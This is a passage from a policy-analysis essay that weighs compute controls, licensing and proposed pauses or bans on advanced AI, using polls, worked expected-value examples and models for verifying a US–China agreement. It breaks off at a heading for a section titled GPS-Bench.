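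Off-switches are much further from being ready. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small blocks on the chip would each need a regular cryptographic permit, and the chip would fail if the permits stopped. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would add only 400 million to a chip that has 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent, but the design's security is unproven. Current chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software.

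How secure a mechanism must be depends on who might attack it. Companies that want to avoid fees would mostly look for software flaws, and well-funded criminals might also try to extract a chip's secret keys by measuring its power use. Governments have laboratories that can edit individual circuits, although doing this to thousands of chips would be very slow. For attacks by governments, Ansari's standard is that tampering leaves evidence, because it is unrealistic to expect a chip that nobody can defeat. International nuclear inspectors use a similar standard. Governments would also need such evidence to verify a pause.

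Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began now, the mechanisms would matter from about 2032 at the earliest. By then China may make more of its own chips, which would not contain the mechanisms.

### Adopting, enforcing and lasting

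A single feasibility score for compute controls can mislead, because a rule that is easy to adopt may be harder to enforce. The November rule was easy to adopt because it needed no vote in Congress and took effect on the day it was published. Enforcement is harder because a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten operators and use software to train one model across all of them. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and training this way might make the ten sites linked, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

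This kind of evasion is still limited. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Z.AI's delayed flagship model has about 3 trillion, or 300 times as many. If the methods improve enough to close that gap, a limit on each site will be much less effective.

Rules that are easy to adopt can also be easy to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters. The Trump administration revoked it 15 months later. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 to set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

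Reporting duties become less effective over time even if nobody repeals them. The compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 256-fold in four years, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Better algorithms also let dangerous models stay under the threshold, as they do for the FRONTIER Act. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with two to three trillion. If training compute fell in the same proportion as the parameter count, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would drop below the EU threshold.

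Companies can also deliberately stay under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe a developer who trains a large model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the limit. Regulators would struggle to notice, because the EU relies on figures that companies report about themselves, as the United States did under Biden's order.

A simple calculation can combine these parts of feasibility. Suppose a control has a chance *p* of adoption, reaches a share *e* of the compute it targets, and loses a fraction *d* of its remaining effect each year. Its expected effect over its whole life, counted in years of perfect control, is

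p × e / d

A rule that is already in force, reaches half its target and loses a quarter of its effect each year is worth 1 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 years of full effect. A law with a 40 per cent chance of passing that reaches 80 per cent of its target and loses 10 per cent of its effect a year is worth 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 3.2 years. The law is better, even though it will probably not pass. But if it depended on chips that would not be in use for six years, and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, its value would fall to 3.2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.7 years, and the rule would be better. These invented numbers illustrate how the delay before on-chip mechanisms start working could matter as much as the politics.

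### National advantage and shared risk

Desirability is just as hard to reduce to one score, because people want compute controls for different reasons. The stated aim of the November rule is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests. Its text mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Someone with this aim wants Chinese developers to fall behind, but someone who worries that any developer, American or Chinese, might build a catastrophic system wants the total risk to fall and may not care who is ahead.

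Export licences and the remote-access rule score well on national advantage, but their effect on shared risk is disputed. They place no limits on what American companies build, though a larger lead might give those companies time to be careful. The controls might also make China less willing to join the kind of agreement that experts at the Council on Foreign Relations saw as the most likely route to binding rules.

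Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this decade, about 4 per cent in total. Chip controls would cut the Chinese share to 1 per cent, leaving 3 per cent. A safety agreement would cut both shares to 1 per cent, leaving 2 per cent, but chip controls would rule it out. If the agreement has probability *q* without the controls, the expected risk is 4 − 2*q* per cent, so the controls are better only if *q* is below one half. Most people would currently put *q* far below that, which favours the controls even if only the total risk matters. But the benefit of the controls would be smaller if a longer lead made American companies more reckless, which this calculation leaves out.

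By contrast, a reporting duty does almost nothing to slow a foreign rival, and it imposes some cost on domestic companies. It is more useful for reducing shared risk, because a regulator who learns of a dangerous training run can ask about precautions before the model exists.

The desirability of an off-switch depends on who controls it. If the US government alone could disable chips around the world, it would gain great power over other countries, and many of them would refuse to buy the chips. Ansari rates remote disablement as needing research technically but, because of these objections, as speculative politically. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve certain uses. This would be worth less to someone who wants American advantage, but someone who wants to reduce shared risk should prefer it, and other countries might accept it more easily.

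### Whether one measure dominates another

The table ranks the four measures from the point of view of the US federal government in December 2026, with 1 as the best. Feasibility includes enforcement and how long a control would last. Desirability assumes that each measure works and that the government adopts it alone. The ranks are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Feasibility | National advantage | Shared risk |
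|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | 1 | 2 | 3 (tied) |
| Remote-access rule | 2 | 3 | 3 (tied) |
| Reporting above a training threshold | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Limits built into chips | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For national advantage, export licences dominate both the remote-access rule and the reporting duty. Chip limits are not dominated, because no other proposal would be as useful if it worked. For shared risk, the reporting duty is not dominated either, because it is more desirable than export licences, though less feasible. Someone who cares about both aims has to compare proposals on three scales, which are feasibility and desirability for each aim, so export licences don't dominate the reporting duty for that person either. Anyone who thinks export licences increase shared risk should rank doing nothing above them on that aim.

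Export licences dominate the remote-access rule, but the government can adopt both, and the rule is worth much more when added to the licences than on its own. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing power. With export licences alone, they rent 70 units, so the licences deny them 30. With the remote-access rule alone, they buy chips that provide all 100 units, so the rule denies them nothing. With both, they get perhaps 20 units through smuggling, so the two controls deny them 80. Adding the rule to the licences therefore denies them 50 more units.

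Chip limits also need to be split up before being compared with the other measures. Software that checks a chip's location is close to ready, costs little to run and would help officials enforce existing export licences. An off-switch would do more, because a location check can reveal a smuggled chip but can't stop it from working. However, the off-switch would take years longer and provoke far more opposition abroad. Neither dominates the other, and a legislator who treats them as one proposal may reject the location check because of objections that apply only to the off-switch.

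## A pause or ban on advanced AI

A pause or ban would make companies stop building more capable AI systems, whereas licences and compute controls let them continue if they meet certain conditions. Proposals for a pause or ban differ in what would have to stop and what would allow it to restart.

| Version | What would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training systems above a set level | On a set date |
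| Conditional pause | The same | When a regulator has rules in place, or when systems pass safety tests |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI that surpasses people at most mental work or could overpower humanity | Never, or only if scientists and the public agree to lift it |
| Ban on AI that builds better AI | Using AI to develop its own successors | Depends on the law |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company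 paused. A fixed term is easy to check, but six months can pass without anyone learning how to make the systems safer.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and restrict research towards superintelligence.

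The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. This would be an indirect pause, since companies could still train new models in their existing data centres.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar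 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

This pause would end once the rules existed, even if nobody had shown that a system was safe. An administration that wanted to speed up AI could write lax rules within weeks. But if the condition were very strict, such as requiring companies to prove that a system was safe when nobody knew how, the pause would become a ban.

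The ban on superintelligence depends on how the term is defined, and the sponsors have already changed their definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably fit that description. In the version they introduced, a system must exceed human performance in most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Both definitions describe what a finished system can do, but a company needs to know before training starts whether the law forbids the result. Regulators would probably have to use computing power as a stand-in, which would have the same loopholes as other compute thresholds.

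Casar has said that his and Sanders's bill to ban AI superintelligence targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a temporary ban on the practice (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026). In November the magazine Reason reported that Casar considered a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

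A ban on self-improvement alone covers less, so it may win more votes, but it is harder to write. If the law forbids only development without human input, a company can comply by having one employee approve each step. If it forbids all AI assistance, it would stop engineers at AI companies from using ordinary coding tools.

### What the polls show

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September found that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Labow reports no question about a pause, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only safety tests or a tax.

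Other polls used more direct questions, and the results depended on the options offered. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14 per cent chose the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from two weeks earlier in which 48 per cent favoured a pause, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent did not know.

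The 18-point gap between 48 and 30 per cent is probably largely due to one question having no middle option. Many people who choose a pause over full speed would prefer slowing down to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans wanted to slow AI and very few wanted to stop it completely. Support looks highest in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), where just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers proved their systems safe, but the institute campaigns for such measures and chose the questions.

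These results do not show whether Americans would support a pause if Chinese companies kept developing advanced AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in the lead, but 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. People who hold both views could support a treaty and oppose an American pause without one.

Opinion polls are also a poor guide to how much people care. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey from around the start of June in which 27 per cent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of all voters listed AI among their top two issues, and about nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not list it. By November, AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were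 not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one in their community. But a person can object to a data centre's noise or water use without having a view on what companies train inside it.

Concern about AI has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals worried that AI will end humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent. A pause needs support from both parties if the president opposes it, so the conservative figure is a better guide to its feasibility than the average.

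### Washington, Beijing and verification

The Sanders-Casar bill faced what the Los Angeles Times called "long odds" when Republicans controlled Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers, and Democrats won both in November. But supporters must reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump can veto it. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". That month, El Balad reports, he and about twenty technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures, with no new binding federal rules.

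The Chinese government supports international cooperation on AI, but that falls well short of supporting a pause. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The action plan that Beijing published with the proposal calls for faster development and wider use of AI as well as attention to safety, and does not propose a halt.

Casar wants to combine an American pause with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He argues that limits at home would show Beijing that the United States was serious, and would directly slow Chinese companies because they train their models on American ones. At the same event, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, dismissed the idea that China would follow if America limited itself.

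If American companies paused alone, Chinese developers would lose a source of training data but could continue their own research. Beijing would also have less to gain from a treaty, because it would already have what it wanted from the United States. A pause that lapsed after six months unless China joined would preserve some American bargaining power, and American developers would lose little of their lead if China refused.

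Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Sanders answers people who call a treaty impossible by citing Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed a nuclear arms agreement despite their opposed political systems. The precedent is better than it may sound, because their 1987 treaty abolished intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites, four years after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks. But it is one success among many attempts, and the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed.

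A ban on training advanced AI would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors could count, because a data centre that answers customers' questions can also train a forbidden model. A country with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in five weeks at a third of full speed. An inspector who came every three months could miss even the slower run. Verification would therefore need continuous monitoring of large sites, an agreed list of where the chips are, and enough confidence that no large undeclared site exists. The tamper-evident chips that would help most are years away.

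A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder still to verify, because the forbidden activity is research, which can look like any other software work. The experiments may also need far fewer chips than a large training run. Inspectors would have to read code and interview staff, which companies and governments would resist to protect their secrets.

### Putting catastrophe first

Supporters of a pause can accept that it is unlikely and still rank it first. They can argue that human extinction would end everything people value and leave nobody to repair the damage, so no gain in income or health could make up for it. On this view, people should first choose whatever most reduces the risk of extinction and consider other benefits only to break ties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a milder version, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability that humanity avoids an existential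 catastrophe.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. If he is right, an effective worldwide pause would reduce the risk more than almost any other measure.

Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe may still do better to back a modest law than a campaign for a pause. Suppose a worldwide pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and a serious campaign has a 2 per cent chance of achieving one. The campaign then reduces the risk by 0.06 points on average. A modest law that would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, but has a 70 per cent chance of passing, reduces it by 0.07 points on average, so this person should choose the law. They would favour the campaign only if they ranked proposals by how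 much each would reduce the risk if it succeeded, ignoring the odds.

Even when it accounts for probabilities, a strict priority for avoiding catastrophe has a second problem, because nearly every decision changes the risk slightly. Suppose a government can fund either a hospital that would save 5,000 lives or one more AI safety inspector, who would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. If extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today, the inspector would save 80 lives on average. Strict priority still requires the government to hire the inspector. It would require the same if the hospital saved 5 million lives, and the government would have to keep hiring inspectors until no spending on safety could reduce the risk any further.

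Most people don't treat their own survival this way. They drive to see friends, although staying at home would be a little safer. A supporter of the strict priority can reply that extinction, unlike the death of one person, leaves nobody behind. This is a strong reason to count extinction as far worse than 8 billion separate deaths, but not to give preventing it priority over everything else, however small the reduction in risk.

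Relaxing the strict priority with a threshold creates other problems. If the government ignored any change in the risk smaller than one in 10,000, it could build the hospital, but it would also ignore each of 50 measures that cut the risk by one in 20,000. Together, those measures would cut it by one in 400, saving 20 million lives on average. The government could instead set a maximum level, say a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. But if the present risk is 9 per cent and no available option would bring it below 1 per cent, the threshold doesn't help the government choose between them. Telling it to get as close as possible brings back the strict priority.

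### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Expected value avoids absolute priority, since the hospital ranks above the inspector when it saves enough lives. But this changes if future generations count. Suppose humanity would have 100 trillion descendants if it survived. A one in 100 million chance of saving them is worth a million lives on average, so the inspector ranks above the hospital again. If the future population were larger, a much smaller chance would be enough. A far-fetched claim about a vast enough benefit could then outweigh every ordinary good. Philosophers call this result fanaticism.

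One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day. But people can divide a risk into pieces that each fall below the limit. A factory with a one in 20,000 chance of exploding on any given day falls below Buffon's limit every day, though it has about a 17 per cent chance of exploding within ten years.

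Other philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, accept fanaticism because avoiding it also has strange consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this with a series of options. The first is a certain benefit. The second is a 99.9 per cent chance of a benefit many times larger, which looks like an improvement. Each further step lowers the probability by a thousandth of itself and multiplies the benefit again. After 10,000 steps the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. Someone who thinks that every step is an improvement, and that a series of improvements always leads to something better, must prefer the last gamble to the certain benefit. To avoid this, she has to reject one particular step, although it looks just like the others, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

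The case for a pause does not depend on tiny probabilities, so its supporters don't need to settle this dispute. A 2 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 3 percentage points is a 6 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people routinely insure themselves against dangers of that size. Even one campaigner's contribution can matter without counting distant generations. If she raises the probability of a pause by one in 10 million, and a pause would save on average 240 million people alive today, her expected contribution is 24 lives.

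Anyone who counts a one in a million chance that a pause saves everyone must also count a one in a million chance that it does the reverse. There is a small chance, for example, that a pause leads to a war over enforcement, or leaves people without an AI-designed vaccine in a pandemic. When probabilities are this small, people often can't tell whether a pause is more likely to save everyone or do the reverse.

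### The expected value of a pause

The main benefit of a pause is time for safety research and for building institutions that can use it. The main drawbacks are that a pause would delay the benefits of advanced AI, shift development towards less careful companies, and do damage if the attempt failed.

If a three-year pause delayed medical advances that save 2 million lives a year, 6 million people would die as a result. If the pause also cut the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points, the expected saving would be 240 million of the people alive today, or 40 times as many. A cut of 0.075 points would be enough to offset the delay. But if someone thinks the total risk is only 0.1 per cent and that a pause would remove a third of it, the expected saving is about 2.7 million lives, fewer than the 6 million lost to the delay. So people who disagree about a pause often disagree mostly about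 the size of the risk.

The shift to other developers can turn the benefit into a harm. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a careful company builds the first dangerously capable system, with an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance that a less careful one does, with a 15 per cent risk. The overall risk is

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 = 9.4 per cent

Now suppose that only the careful companies pause, and that three years of research lowers their risk to 5 per cent. If their chance of being first is q, the overall risk is 5q + 15(1 − q) per cent, which is below the 9.4 per cent risk without a pause only if q is above 0.56. If q fell to 0.4, the pause would raise the overall risk to 11 per cent. If everyone paused, the careful companies' chance of being first would stay at 80 per cent and the others' at 20 per cent. Their risks might fall to 5 and 12 per cent respectively,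 and the overall risk would then be 6.4 per cent, 3 points lower than without a pause.

The word "pause" therefore covers both a proposal that might prevent a catastrophe and one that might make it more likely. The leading Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so a three-year American pause would probably use up the whole lead, while a pause of a few months might not. Casar argues that Chinese developers depend on American models. If he is right, q falls more slowly, and a longer pause is safe.

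Critics add that a pause on training might only postpone progress. If companies kept buying chips and improving their algorithms during a three-year pause, their AI could improve suddenly when it ended. A pause that limited the number of new chips would make that jump smaller, but it would be a greater burden on everyone who uses chips for something else.

A failed attempt could also increase the risk. Suppose that losing a fight over a pause would add 0.05 points to the risk by delaying a modest safety law, and that success would reduce the risk by 3 points. The attempt then breaks even at a probability of success of 0.05 / 3.05, or about 1.6 per cent. At 2 per cent it is barely worthwhile, and a small error in the estimated probability or the estimated harm from delay would reverse the answer. Nobody can forecast whether a worldwide pause will pass to within half a percentage point.

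### Low odds that depend on beliefs

The forecast can also affect the result, because the people who make and read it help to determine whether a pause passes. Suppose that 25 of the 100 US senators would always vote for a pause, 35 never would, and 40 would do so only if they expected it to pass, since they don't want to anger donors over a bill that fails. The bill would get 25 votes if everyone expected it to fail and 65, enough to end debate and pass it, if everyone expected it to pass. Either expectation would prove correct without showing what senators think of a pause.

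Company leaders describe their positions in similar terms. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would also stop, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. In September Amodei called on developers to pace their advances, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Each may be sincere and still keep developing advanced AI because he expects the others to.

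The public may be in a similar position. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, most people expected developers to build superhuman AI even though nearly two-thirds supported a pause. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. People who feel this way are unlikely to write to their senators, which makes a pause look less popular than it is.

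Calling a pause infeasible can therefore help to make it so. An analyst who gives it a low score because other analysts do has added no evidence. A better survey would ask experts how likely a pause is as things stand, and how likely they would think it if they knew that most of its potential supporters would back it openly. A large difference would show that the obstacle is partly a coordination problem, which people can reduce. Senators could sign a pledge that binds them only once 60 have signed, so that nobody has to commit alone. Treaties often take effect only after enough countries ratify them. This doesn't guarantee success. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never taken effect because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

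The effect also has limits. Trump's stated objection to a pause is that restrictions would help China, not that a pause would fail, and 65 Senate votes would be two short of overriding his veto. Company leaders give up little by making conditional promises while the condition remains unmet, and a leader who expected China to refuse could make one without expecting to have to keep it. The effect does not justify campaigners exaggerating their chances. If they persuade 40 senators that a bill will pass and it then fails, those senators will be harder to persuade next time.

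### Campaigning for a pause and enacting one

A campaign can change policy even if its own proposal fails. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggested that the bill, even if it did not pass, showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. A testing law may become easier to pass if legislators who reject a ban feel they must offer voters something else.

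Suppose a campaign has a 2 per cent chance of producing a worldwide pause, which would cut the risk by 3 points. It has a 15 per cent chance of producing a testing law that would not have passed otherwise, worth 0.5 points, and a 10 per cent chance of provoking a backlash that defeats other safety rules, which costs 0.3 points. Its expected effect is

0.02 × 3 + 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.105 points

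More than half of the gain comes from the testing law. Counting only the pause, the campaign would score 0.06 points. If its opponents were right that the backlash was twice as likely, the total would fall to 0.075. The evidence for these side effects is thin. YouGov's figures show liberals and conservatives diverging, but not whether campaigns for a pause contributed.

Enacting a pause raises different questions from campaigning for one. A senator might think that an American pause without China would increase the danger, and so vote against a bill imposing one, yet campaign for a treaty binding both countries. She might also co-sponsor the Sanders-Casar bill, which requires her signature and perhaps loses her some donors, but refuse to spend a year trying to pass it. Her position is consistent as long as she tells voters which of these she is doing. If she campaigns for an immediate pause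 while relying on it to fail, she could turn out to be wrong in a Senate where 40 votes depend on what everyone expects.

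## Ranking the three proposals together

Suppose a coalition of legislators and campaign groups has to choose between a pause, licensing and compute controls. The table gives its scores for these and for two milder options, a disclosure law and voluntary commitments by companies. The numbers are illustrative, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Proposal | Value if it works | Chance if tried | Value if the attempt fails | Expected value |
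|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 100 | 0.05 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Licensing | 40 | 0.25 | −1 | 9.25 |
| Compute controls | 30 | 0.50 | −2 | 14 |
| Disclosure law | 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 8 |
| Voluntary commitments | 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 3.5 |

Dominance removes only voluntary commitments, because the disclosure law is both better and more likely to succeed.

Ranking by desirability first puts the pause on top. Ranking by feasibility first puts the disclosure law on top, as long as the coalition has already ruled out doing nothing. Compute controls have the highest expected value, at 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 = 14. If the coalition drops every proposal with less than a 0.2 chance of success and takes the most desirable of the rest, it chooses licensing.

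As with the senator's bills, the winner depends on the minimum. The pause wins if the minimum chance is at most 0.05, licensing from there up to 0.25, compute controls from there up to 0.5, and the disclosure law from there up to 0.8.

Voluntary commitments have a higher expected value than the pause, even though they are dominated and the pause is not. These results are consistent, because being dominated means only that the coalition has a better option than voluntary commitments.

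### How far the numbers can move

The strike's break-even formula assumed that failure costs the same whatever the workers demand. Here the costs differ, so the formula has to use the best rival's expected value, E. For a proposal worth V if it works and costing c if it fails,

break-even chance = (E + c) / (V + c)

The pause ranks equal to compute controls at a chance of 19/105, or about 0.18, which is more than three times the 0.05 in the table. If its chance stays at 0.05, the pause overtakes compute controls only at a value above 375, which is 12.5 times the value of working compute controls. Smaller changes to both numbers would also be enough, such as a chance of 0.10 and a value above 185.

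The pause is also close to being worse than doing nothing. If the loss from a failed attempt were 5.3 instead of 5, the pause's expected value would be slightly negative.

Compute controls have a fairly safe lead over licensing. Licensing would come first only if the chance for compute controls fell from 0.50 to 0.35 or its own chance rose from 0.25 to 0.37. Staff who overrate the coalition's influence will probably overrate it for every proposal. Halving all five chances doesn't change the order of the expected values, which fall to 6 for compute controls, 4.1 for licensing and 4 for the disclosure law.

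### Proposals that contain one another

A government can adopt several of these proposals together, and a serious pause would include some of the others. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which amounts to licensing. The treaty would also restrict chip exports and allow clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities.

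Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for this treaty today, and they propose stages that build up to it. Compute controls would then be a step towards a pause, so a coalition that supported both could work on one without abandoning the other.

Combining measures can make a proposal harder to achieve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) design a "pause button" that combines limits built into hardware, systems for tracking chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. If each measure had an independent 0.6 chance of adoption, the chance of getting all three would be about 0.22. If the second and third each had a 0.8 chance once the earlier ones were adopted, it would be about 0.38.

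A licensing law is worth the 40 in the table only if someone funds the regulator, just as the senator's strong bill needed competent testers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends judging a country's AI policies together as a portfolio, because a statute may create a duty but leave later rules to determine how it operates.

### Why monitoring matters to a pause

States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check what others are doing, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much checking a pause between two rival countries would need. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time. If the other country does catch it, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. Cheating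 therefore stops paying when the chance of being caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

The time available for catching a cheat gets shorter during the pause. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake the leader in secret. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years the country that is behind would need less than six months. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and their cost eventually exceeds the 1.5 points that each country gains from the agreement. In the example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

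The payoffs are assumptions, so these dates are not forecasts, but the model gives good reason to think that chip registries and location checks, adopted for other purposes, could make a later pause easier to agree on and maintain. Two independent methods, each with a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, would together have a 36 per cent chance, enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause. This protection is limited, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a much more demanding aim, such as making a secret training run take more than 100 times as long.

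AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China that, in Gan's summary, would stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That pause is nearly twice as long as the 31.8 months gained from cheaper monitoring in the model. Supporters are optimistic about verification. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the planners' estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world had 10 million advanced chips, 150,000 would remain untraced, enough for a very large training run. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the danger from covert projects grows with the length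 of a pause, which is one reason the planners prefer a temporary halt to a permanent one.

The coalition can include this effect in its ranking, as the senator did with the testing office. Suppose having compute controls in place would raise the chance of a pause from 0.05 to 0.15. A campaign for a pause would then be worth 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 5 = 10.75, instead of 0.25. Since the controls have an even chance of success, the prospect of a later pause campaign adds about 5.4 to their value, bringing it to 19.4. The coalition should push for the controls first and return to the pause if they pass.

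This depends on the type of control. Export restrictions aimed at China might make it less interested in a treaty and lower the chance of a pause to 0.02. The coalition would then drop the pause and lose almost nothing, because it expected only 0.25 from the pause campaign. Someone who valued a pause at 400 would lose about 12 points if those restrictions passed, and should prefer chip monitoring that both countries could accept.

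### Choosing a package

Campaigns compete for the same staff, money and favours even when the laws are compatible. Suppose the coalition has ten staff, and the chances in the table are based on ten people working on the pause, seven on licensing, six on compute controls or four on the disclosure law. The coalition can campaign for compute controls and the disclosure law together. If their benefits add up, the package is worth 14 + 8 = 22, far more than putting all ten people on the pause. A group with only four staff should choose the disclosure law, because it can't run the larger campaigns properly.

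Adding expected values works only when the benefits don't overlap. A licensing system would probably make companies disclose their safety plans anyway, so a separate disclosure law would help only if licensing failed. The chance of that is three in four, so the disclosure law adds 6 instead of 8, and the pair is worth 15.25 instead of 17.25.

A single feasibility score is especially misleading for a package. If the two campaigns succeed independently, the chance of getting both compute controls and the disclosure law is 0.4, and the chance of getting at least one is 0.9. A coalition that recorded only 0.4 would wrongly conclude that adding the disclosure campaign had made its plan less feasible.

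The five proposals make 31 packages, which an analyst could score by hand, but twenty proposals would make more than a million. Software might help with that many, but the two tools below, both from 2026, assess proposals one at a time.

### GPS-Bench

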